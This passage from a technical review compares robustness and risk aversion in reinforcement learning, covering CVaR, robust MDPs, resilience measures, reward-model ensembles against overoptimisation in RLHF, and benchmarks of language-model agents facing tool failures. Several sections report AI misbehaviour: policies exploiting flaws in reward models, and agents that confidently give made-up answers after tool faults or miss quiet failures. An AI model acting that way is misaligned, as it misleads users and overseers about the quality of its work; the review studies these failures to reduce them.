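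They then tested the policies in eight unfamiliar simulated settings, with changes to the dynamics, contacts, sensor noise and terrain, and on a real robot. The risk-averse policy had nearly twice the mean return of an ordinary PPO policy under disturbances, and nearly twice its average return in the bad tail. Both policies were trained with domain randomisation, which varied joint stiffness and damping and added sensor noise, so the comparison measures what CVaR added to domain randomisation.

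Some theory supports this result. Zeng and Dixit cite earlier work by Ying and colleagues, who showed that the higher the value of a policy's worst state, the less the policy loses when the transition probabilities change. That value is hard to raise directly, so CVaR serves as a substitute.

However, a cautious gait that copes with rocks can be needlessly slow on flat ground. Zeng and Dixit therefore trained policies at several CVaR levels and had the robot choose among them with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. Within two minutes of operation, it found the policy with the highest mean return in the new environment. Because the policy is chosen by its mean return, the CVaR level α is a setting for robustness here and doesn't express how much the robot's owner dislikes risk.

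The baselines, which included CPPO and two methods that maximise CVaR directly, all used the same network sizes and settings. This is fairer than taking each one's settings from a different project, but it doesn't mean they were equally well tuned, because settings that suit one algorithm can make another unstable. CPPO was unstable in these experiments. The direct CVaR methods learned less from successful runs because they gave those runs little weight. The study supports adding CVaR to domain randomisation, but it doesn't show that CVaR matches RARL or M2TD3, because none of the baselines was an adversarial or max-min method.

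### Putting more weight on difficult simulators

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) compares a risk-based method with adversarial training. The paper's own algorithm, RAPO, adds caution in two places. First, it replaces the average value of the next state with the worst average over a KL set. A small neural network estimates how pessimistic this calculation should be for each state and action, so RAPO doesn't have to solve a separate optimisation problem every time.

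Second, RAPO trains more often in simulators where the policy does badly. It reweights simulators by exp(−β × value), just as the adversary behind entropic risk reweights outcomes. If two equally weighted simulators have values of 100 and 80 and β is 0.1, the one with the value of 80 receives 88% of the weight. A limit on the KL divergence from the original weights determines β. Both parts of RAPO deal with uncertainty about the model, and Kim and Sreenath explicitly leave aleatoric uncertainty outside its scope.

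The RAPO experiments used four simulated walking robots and scaled mass, inertia, friction or motor strength from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, while training covered only 0.8 to 1.2. On Walker, RAPO's mean return was close to PPO's inside the training range and higher than every baseline's outside it. PPO collapsed outside the range, domain randomisation delayed the decline, RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was conservative. Removing either part of RAPO made it less robust, and removing both had the largest effect. Using more simulators also helped. On Walker, the normalised return rose from 0.65 with 4 simulators to 0.73 with 16, but only to 0.75 with 32.

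A harder task required a drone to move a weight hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used weights up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m, and the test used 0.5 kg and 1 m. The test also doubled the range of the random forces on the drone.

| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, changed conditions | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
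| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

EPOpt, the risk-based baseline, did somewhat better than RARL under changed conditions. It had no clear advantage over domain randomisation, because its error was slightly smaller but it crashed slightly more often. It was also the least accurate method under training conditions. This is a much weaker result for CVaR than Zeng and Dixit's, but the tasks and algorithms differ too much to say why.

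The errors leave out runs that crashed, which makes PPO in particular look better than it was. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can only give multiples of 5%, so at least the 12% and 16% rates must have been calculated some other way. If RAPO was tested on 20 episodes, its record of no crashes is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%. All the methods had the same number of training runs and the same network size, but RAPO used more computation per step.

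### Separating caution about the model from caution about luck

If a risk-averse policy does well in a changed environment, the reason could be how it treats chance outcomes, or that training also made it cautious about the model. Han and colleagues can separate the two because at every step their agent applies one risk measure to chance and another to uncertainty about the model.

Han and colleagues first make their agent neutral about chance and compare it with ordinary Q-learning and two robust versions of Q-learning, one based on KL sets and the other on Wasserstein sets. They then give the agent CVaR for chance and compare it with an agent that learns nested CVaR without the extra caution about the model. If both agents use the same CVaR level, they treat chance the same way, so a difference between them in a changed environment should come from caution about the model. They report advantages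 in both risk sensitivity and robustness.

Like Wang and Zhou's agent, this agent becomes less cautious about its model as data accumulate. If the environment changes after that, the agent is hardly better protected than one that uses nested CVaR alone. Its beliefs describe what it doesn't know about the training environment, which may have little to do with later changes.

### Does robust training reduce bad luck?

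To test whether robust training makes a policy risk-averse, an experiment has to keep the physics the same as in training and look at the worst runs. The drone experiment comes close, because a crash is the kind of bad outcome a risk-averse user wants to avoid, and every robust method crashed less often than PPO. But the test changed the weight and the cable as well as strengthening the random forces, so the lower crash rates could come from handling the new physics better. Under training conditions, Kim and Sreenath report only the average error, which is practically equal for RAPO and PPO.

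The drawer task in *RobustRLlib* shows that a policy can be robust in one respect and unsafe in another. Domain randomisation and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs under changed conditions. SPiDR kept the strain on the robot's joints within a set limit in 84% of runs, while domain randomisation never did. The comparison was unequal because only SPiDR's training included that limit, but it shows that training for success across many simulators does not necessarily limit a harm that the objective leaves out.

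Robustness and risk aversion may also look more alike in simulated robots than they do elsewhere. On most of these walking tasks, the same action in the same state has the same result, so luck comes mainly from the starting position and the policy's own random choices. Once training varies the physics, much of the difference between good and bad runs comes from that variation, so a method that improves the worst runs has to cope with difficult physics. In financial trading, returns vary a great deal even when the model of the market is exactly right. A risk-averse trading agent could therefore guard mostly against ordinary bad luck and remain exposed to errors in the model.

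## Does preparing for the worst case help an agent recover from it?

Preparing for the worst case does not always help an agent recover from it. A robust policy performs well while conditions are bad, but it may be poor at returning to normal afterwards. Recovery is also impossible after some losses.

### Losses that cannot be undone

The delivery robot described at the start had a 1% chance of destruction on each trip through the crowd. Its chance of surviving 100 trips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the true figure is 5% per trip, the chance is 0.6%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent maximises the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. If any payoff is zero, the product is zero, so good rounds can't make up for a bad one as they could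 in a sum.

An owner who knows that each delivery carries a 1% chance of losing the robot can decide whether the deliveries are worth the risk. If the true chance is 5%, a risk-averse robot that assumes 1% will underestimate the danger. For example, if it requires at least a 90% chance of survival, it will make 10 trips, but its actual chance of surviving them is only 60%. A robot with the same requirement that also planned for any rate up to 5% would stop after two trips.

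More data normally reduces uncertainty about the model, but here the robot has to risk destruction to collect it. Ruling out a loss rate of 5% per trip with 95% confidence takes 59 trips without a loss. Even if the true rate is 1%, the chance of losing the robot during those trips is 45%.

Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that the agent can make up for any mistake. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterward. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Robustness doesn't help, because each action leads to low reward forever under one of the two possible models.

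Their solution is to give the agent a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what the mentor did in one state is nearly right in similar states. Under standard assumptions, the agent's average loss of reward relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The 2024 paper shows why some assumptions are necessary. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

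The 2025 paper also criticises guarantees that compare an agent only with the best it could have done from wherever it ended up. An agent in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, since every action there is equally bad. Similarly, a measure of recovery that starts after the disruption doesn't show whether the agent could have avoided the disruption.

### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience is the ability to regain performance after a disruption, but researchers disagree about whether the agent may learn while it recovers. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) defines resilience as recovery from environmental changes through continued learning. A robust policy keeps its performance in a changed system without further training.

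Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, test a fixed policy instead. A perturbation u leaves the system in a disturbed state s_u and then stops, and the policy continues from there:

resilience(π) = E over u of E over s_u of E[Σ γ^t × r_t | start in s_u, follow π].

Their robustness score is the average return while the perturbation is still active.

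The two definitions of resilience suit different events. After a gust knocks a drone off course, the air may calm, and a fixed policy can fly the drone back. A bent propeller changes the drone permanently, so the agent may have to learn to fly it again. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) instead measures resilience by how many disturbances it takes to break a winning strategy, which is closer to robustness. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures the extra work needed to return to acceptable performance, relative to the work that remained when the disruption began.

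With a fixed policy, planning for the worst model can slow recovery. Suppose a gust has blown a drone away from its post with 20 steps left, and each step at the post earns 10. The direct route back takes 2 steps and a sheltered route takes 6, so in calm air the direct route earns 180 and the sheltered route earns 140. If the gusts continue, the direct route ends in a crash 30% of the time and earns an average of 126, while the sheltered route still earns 140. A robust planner that allows for more gusts takes the sheltered route. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the gusts have stopped, so the robust policy scores 140 and an ordinary one scores 180.

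### Robust teams that recover badly

Li and colleagues trained teams of agents to control robotic hands, drones, traffic and the voltage in power networks. They tested the teams under 13 kinds of perturbation. Six distort what the agents observe, six alter their actions, and one changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles. Each team received one score for ordinary performance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. Combining 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings and five random seeds required training 3,060 teams, and the 27 scores for each team bring the total to 82,620 experiments.

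Two cases with pairs of drones show that robustness and resilience don't always go together. (The paper's headings for the two cases are swapped.) In the first case, the drones had to reach a shared goal among obstacles. When Li and colleagues added more and larger obstacles, the drones still reached the goal with only minor collisions, so they were robust. To test resilience, the researchers removed the extra obstacles and started the drones from a disturbed state, which happened to be close to the goal. One drone accelerated too quickly, overshot and had to turn back, and both then struggled to hold their position. Normal runs started farther away, so the drones probably had little practice starting so close.

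In the second case, each drone had its own goal, and an adversary added small errors to what the drones observed. They reached roughly the right places but could not hold their positions. Once the errors stopped, the drones flew to their goals without trouble, so they were resilient but not robust.

Under mild perturbations, the teams that performed best in ordinary conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened steadily as the perturbations did more damage, with a correlation between damage and link strength of magnitude 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Under severe perturbations, robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other.

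Protection against one kind of perturbation also did not reliably carry over to another. A team that coped with disturbed actions could fail when its observations were wrong, and one that coped with small errors affecting every agent could fail when a single agent had a large one. Li and colleagues found significantly lower correlations between these categories than within them, though this does not show that the categories are uncorrelated, as they claim. Of the three algorithms, MADDPG coped best with disturbed actions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training.

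These results show that robustness and resilience can differ, but not whether training for the worst case improves recovery. The paper's robustness score is an average over perturbations, except for changes to the environment, where it is the worst result from 50 runs. Some of the adversaries learn to do as much harm as possible, but most of the teams never trained against any perturbation.

Changing the training settings alone raised resilience by an average of 60% and robustness by 35%. These gains are probably inflated, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the same scores they used to measure the gains. Changing the settings also raised the resilience of ERNIE, a robust training method, by 83%. That figure compares ERNIE with itself under different settings, so it doesn't show whether ERNIE recovers better than an ordinary method.

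### How long a power grid takes to recover

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measured recovery by how long it took. They tested a trained agent that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. The tests corrupted the data the agent received, but not the grid itself. Some errors were random, some came from an attacker that calculated the most harmful small changes at every step, and some came from an attacker that had learned when and how to corrupt the data.

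The degradation time runs from the start of the perturbation to the lowest reward, and the restoration time runs from there to the highest reward that follows. In one episode, the reward fell for about 190 five-minute steps (roughly 16 hours) and recovered over about 110 (roughly 9 hours). The table gives averages in steps over 35 episodes. The last column shows how long the grid took to return towards the state it would have been in without the false data.

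| Source of false data | Degradation, by reward | Restoration, by reward | Restoration, by grid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 431–480 | 393–527 | 288–339 |
| Calculated attack | 476 | 467 | 452 |
| Learned attack | 424 | 518 | 1,057 |

The learned attack was by far the most harmful. It cut the total reward, the time before the grid failed and the reward per action to below 30% of their normal levels. The times based on reward make it look only about as bad as random errors, because they measure how long a fall in reward lasts but not how deep it is, and they count the highest later reward as restoration even if it is well below normal. Times based on the grid's state show the difference much better. By that measure, restoration took more than three and a half days on average under the learned attack.

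These times are not comparable with Li and colleagues' scores, although both studies test fixed policies. Here the agent keeps receiving false data while it recovers, so the restoration time partly measures robustness.

### Agents whose tools fail

Language model agents call tools such as databases and file systems, and those calls can fail. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed a failure, changed their plan and still reached the right result. In 1,920 trials with six models, the agents treated a result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Asking the agents to check every result made no difference.

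Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in the same state as a run without a fault. Even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults tested, only a missing tool clearly lowered this rate, to 39.9%. It was also the only fault that retrying could not fix, so recovery depended mostly on whether the agent could undo the fault. The rate after a wrong value was 60.4%, but the measure doesn't cover what the agent tells its user, so an agent could count as recovered and still report the wrong figure.

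Models that reason at length before acting changed their plans 10.4 percentage points more often than their ordinary counterparts. They noticed problems 9.3 points less often and recovered about equally often. Today's leading models are newer and may cope better. In a November 2026 study, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. In 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault, the agent ended by confidently giving a made-up answer. The type of fault affected how agents failed more than the choice of model did.

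Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a single number for recovery, called expected recovery regret. It is the average discounted loss from failures and the cost of dealing with them, minus the loss of the best possible recovery policy. Since nobody knows the best policy, they estimate the regret from

efficiency = recovery rate / (1 + λ × cost), and regret ≈ (1 − efficiency) / (1 − γ).

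With a recovery rate of 80%, a cost of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and λ = 0.5, the efficiency is 0.64. At γ = 0.9, the predicted regret is then 3.6.

In Vuddanti and Chittiprolu's tests, a model with no recovery method succeeded in 38.2% of runs, while one given their recovery training and examples of past repairs succeeded in 94.7%. The predicted regret was within 5% of the observed regret for every method. But they define observed regret relative to the best method they tested, which should therefore have a regret of zero. The lowest regret they report is 1.87, so it is unclear what the close match shows.

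Expected recovery regret is an average, so it neither bounds the worst case nor measures the bad tail. An agent that wastes a little effort after every failure can have the same regret as one that usually recovers perfectly but occasionally deletes a database. The theory also assumes that recovery leaves no lasting changes and that the pattern of failures stays the same, which excludes many of the cases where recovery is hardest.

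### Setbacks during training

An agent that recovers by learning may perform worse before it improves. To measure such setbacks, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, borrowed drawdown from finance, which is the fall from the best performance so far. If an agent scores 50, 80, 60, 40, 70 and 90 in successive evaluations, its third, fourth and fifth scores are 20, 40 and 10 below its previous best. Chan and colleagues applied CVaR to these falls. In this example, the average fall over the worst third of the evaluations is 30.

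Chan and colleagues also apply CVaR to the changes between one evaluation and the next. In the example, the largest such drop is 20, so this measure does not show that two drops in a row took the agent 40 below its peak. Drawdown, however, depends on how often the agent is evaluated. With evaluations only at the first, second and fifth points, the largest fall would appear to be 10. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments that evaluate equally often.

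In tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Drawdown describes the learning process, however, and steady training can still produce a risky policy. Chan and colleagues therefore separately apply CVaR to repeated runs of the finished policy, a measure much closer to what a risk-averse agent maximises.

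## How do the two ideas apply to training language models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training language models to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. In the usual version, a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The language model then acts as the policy and trains to maximise

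E[r(x, y)] − κ × KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the language model before this training. The KL term penalises the policy π for moving away from π_ref, and κ sets the size of the penalty. (Most papers write β for κ, but β already stands for the caution parameter of entropic risk here.)

In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. Each action fully determines the next state, so there are no transition probabilities to get wrong. But the reward model may be mistaken, and users may send prompts unlike those in training. Both problems call for robustness. Risk aversion is relevant because the policy chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce a bad response to a prompt it usually handles well.

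### Several reward models instead of one

A policy trained for long enough against one reward model tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models instead of one and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

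Suppose three reward models score response A at 9, 9 and 3, and response B at 5, 6 and 7. The next part explains the formulas used in the last two rows of the table.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 | A |
| Minimum | 3 | 5 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 3 | 5.67 | B |
| KL-robust reward, κ = 1 | 4.09 | 5.69 | B |
| Reward from Bayesian averaging, κ = 1 | 8.60 | 6.31 | A |

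The variance in the third rule is disagreement between models about a single response, so it measures epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty, even though the rule resembles the variance penalty on returns. If the models agreed about every response, the penalty would be zero even for a policy whose responses ranged from excellent to terrible.

Coste and colleagues needed a "true" reward to measure overoptimisation, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained the smaller reward models on its preference labels. In some experiments, they made a quarter of these labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

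The simplest test was to generate up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and pick the one with the highest combined score. With wrong labels in the data, all the combined scores led to better responses than a single reward model, by up to about 75%. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. When the policy was instead trained with PPO, these two methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (κ = 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the responses.

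With wrong labels, disagreement between the reward models rose about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. So the penalty did keep the policy closer to responses on which the models agreed.

### One formula with two signs

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward of each response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and gives two ways to derive a single effective reward to use in its place.

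The robust derivation lets an adversary replace p with another distribution q, at a cost of κ × KL(q‖p). As with returns, the worst case is then entropic risk with β = 1/κ:

−κ × log E[exp(−r/κ)].

Here the formula applies to uncertainty about the reward instead of to chance. As κ approaches 0, it becomes the lowest score among the reward models. If the distribution is normal, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2κ, so Coste and colleagues' variance penalty is exact. For other distributions, the variance penalty can lower the score too much. At κ = 0.5, the penalty gives response A a score of −1, although no reward model scored it below 3. The full formula gives 3.55.

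The Bayesian derivation treats RLHF as a problem of inference. It assumes that a response counts as optimal with a probability proportional to exp(r/κ), then averages this probability over the possible rewards. The effective reward is then

κ × log E[exp(r/κ)].

The two derivations give the same result when the reward is certain, and both results approach the mean as κ grows. Uncertainty lowers the effective reward in the robust version and raises it in the Bayesian one, so in the table the Bayesian reward favours response A more strongly than the mean does.

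This optimism arises from averaging exp(r/κ) over the possible rewards, which gives high rewards far more weight than low ones. Averaging the RLHF objective itself, which is also Bayesian, would use the plain mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. A developer who worries about overoptimisation therefore has no reason to adopt the optimism just because it is Bayesian.

Hahami and colleagues use the same κ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which gives a default of λ = 1/(2κ) for the variance penalty. They acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and could differ. The default can be extreme. Coste and colleagues used a κ of 0.01 in their PPO experiments, which would give a λ of 50, but they found that a λ of 0.5 worked best when picking from many responses. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence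 that the default works. They also point out that small ensembles measure uncertainty poorly. With five reward models, the relative error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Suppose all three reward models overrate long answers, and each gives a score of 9 to a padded response that deserves 4. The mean, the minimum and both of Hahami and colleagues' formulas all give 9, and the variance is 0. No rule that uses only the scores can detect this error. Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the reward.

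Hahami and colleagues' five models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared many errors that came from the data. The paper cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the reward models in an ensemble can fail together.

One approach is to give each ensemble member different data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, do this with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They split the preference data into separate parts, train one policy on each, and favour responses that are likely under all the policies.

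The method draws a response from a single policy and decides whether to keep it. Suppose three policies assign a response probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02. If the response was drawn from the first policy, the method keeps it with probability 0.02/0.2, or 10%, ignoring a correction term. The method takes longer to answer prompts on which the policies disagree because it rejects more responses. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results at 34 billion.

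Training each reward model on separate data helps when the errors come from chance features of particular examples. It doesn't help if the annotators prefer padded answers, because every part of the data then contains the same bias. Splitting the data also leaves less for each model, which is why Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all of it.

### Training on the worst responses

Even with a perfect reward model, a policy that does well on average can occasionally produce something toxic. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR to make such responses rarer. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue comments, many of them toxic, without producing toxic text.

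One algorithm for training language models generates a batch of responses, scores them, and trains the policy on the lowest-scoring fraction α. It starts with the whole batch and shrinks the fraction gradually, because a policy that sees only failures early in training has no successes to learn from.

On the most negative film reviews, GPT-2's average score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training, where higher is better. The scores varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. Risk-averse training also did better on the most toxic prompts in the other two tasks.

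Chaudhary and colleagues found that the risk-averse policy also earned a higher average reward over all prompts, but it may have become less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the reward on test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

However, these results provide little evidence about luck. Each batch mixes many prompts, so the algorithm, like EPOpt, doesn't distinguish bad luck from difficult conditions. The test scores are averages over difficult prompts, so they mainly show that the policy improved on those prompts.

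*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by applying CVaR to the responses to each prompt. Its method also lets the user choose α after training, so one model can be strict for medical advice and relaxed for creative writing. During training, the algorithm draws a value of α for each prompt, and a small network uses it to adjust some of the language model's parameters. This adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

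The main tests used a model with 70 million parameters. The table shows the CVaR of the rewards at two test levels. Higher scores are better in both tasks. The first three rows show results for separate models that Liu and colleagues trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm.

| Training level | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
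| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did about as well as the best separate model at each level, even though its training never included α = 0.2 or 0.8. In the film reviews, caution seems to involve a trade-off. Training on the worst tenth rather than the worst nine-tenths raised the score at α = 0.2 from 0.29 to 0.66, but lowered it at α = 0.8, which is close to the average, from 0.89 to 0.79. The evidence for this trade-off is weak, because the film review scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five runs. There was no trade-off in the safety task, where the most cautious model beat the least cautious one at both levels.

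That last result is odd, because a model that trains at 0.9 should be hard to beat at 0.8. The objective suggests an explanation. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the reward after the KL penalty,

G = r(x, y) − κ × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, π_ref picks each half the time, and κ = 1. The policy that maximizes the mean of G picks the better response 73% of the time. G is then 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62 for the better response and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62 for the worse one. Because G is the same for both responses, its CVaR equals its mean at every α. No other policy has a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no other policy has a higher mean.

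The same argument works for any rewards, so ordinary and risk-averse RLHF have the same best policy if the policy can take any form. The differences in the table must therefore come from the limits of a small network, incomplete training or approximations in the algorithm. Focusing on bad responses may be a more effective way to train such a network. The shared best policy isn't safe in the ordinary sense, because it still gives the response with a reward of 0 in 27% of cases. A developer who wants to prevent this would have to apply CVaR to the reward alone or lower κ.

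CVaR also does not protect against a wrong reward model. If a toxicity classifier misses a subtle insult, that response gets a good score and is not counted among the worst responses. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of scoring models for training and for their main tests, but they also had a separate language model judge the responses, with similar results.

### Prompts unlike those in training

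*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses "distributionally robust" in a third sense, in which the adversary changes how often each kind of training example occurs. The adversary can choose any distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the training data. As with transition probabilities, it moves weight from the best cases to the worst. In practice, the algorithm does this within each small batch of examples.

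The table shows how often reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter model ranked pairs of responses correctly, in percent. The test data came from a different source than the training data.

| ρ | All tasks | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 |

A small radius helped with reasoning but hardly changed the overall result. At ρ = 1, where the adversary can put all the weight on the worst example in each batch, the reward model did worse than guessing. This may be partly because the worst examples in preference data are often mislabeled.

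Mandal and colleagues also trained policies this way with PPO. At ρ = 0.1, the reasoning score rose from 45.9 to 55.9, but it was 48.7 at ρ = 0.2 and 55.8 at ρ = 1. Each figure comes from a single run and the scores vary irregularly with ρ, so much of the gain could be noise.

The algorithm only reweights examples it has, so it cannot prepare a policy for kinds of prompts missing from the data. The policy step also relies on the reward model to identify difficult prompts. If the reward model overrates padded answers, prompts that the policy answers with padding look easy and get less weight.

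This second problem is smaller in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them and gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses. The weights grow exponentially with the loss, so the objective is a smooth version of the worst group's loss, with the same logarithm of exponentials as entropic risk.

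For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with ordinary training. In a separate test, accuracy on the worst group of problems rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

Robust methods usually give up some average performance, but here the averages improved as well, probably because much of ordinary training goes to problems the model can already solve. Results from Panaganti and colleagues' other method support this explanation. That method keeps the problems' weights unchanged and allows more attempts at the difficult ones, without increasing the total number of attempts, and its gains were about as large. These results therefore show that practising difficult problems helps, but they provide little evidence about whether the model is protected from new ones.

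### Tools that behave unexpectedly

When a language model uses tools, the next state is no longer certain. A search may time out, or two tools may have the same name. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, based on faults in real software or on published studies. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all are well behind today's leading models.

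Typing errors and rephrased requests lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or similar tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Runtime errors, such as a time-out on the first call, lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models were more accurate under normal conditions, but their drops in accuracy from runtime errors and misleading descriptions were not reliably smaller.

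Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed tasks, which is domain randomisation rather than training against the worst case. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed at about 64%, and the drop in accuracy caused by misleading descriptions shrank from 45 points to 33.

The training contained no runtime errors, yet the loss from those also fell, from 31.5 points to 23.1. When the first call returned an error, the ordinary model failed in 808 cases. It gave up without calling a tool again in 380 of them and made wrong calls in the other 428. After training on disturbed tasks, the model failed in 702 cases, giving up in about 240 and making wrong calls in about 462. This suggests that the loss fell because the model had become more persistent, which often helped but sometimes only led to a different failure.

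Training directly on a type of error still works better than relying on transfer from other types. In another experiment, training on typing errors, rephrasings and duplicate tools raised accuracy on tasks with misleading descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%.

The benchmark also makes retrying look safer than it is. Every runtime error affects only the first call, and a correct second call earns full credit. In real use, a payment may go through even though the tool reports a time-out, and an agent that has learned to retry would pay twice.
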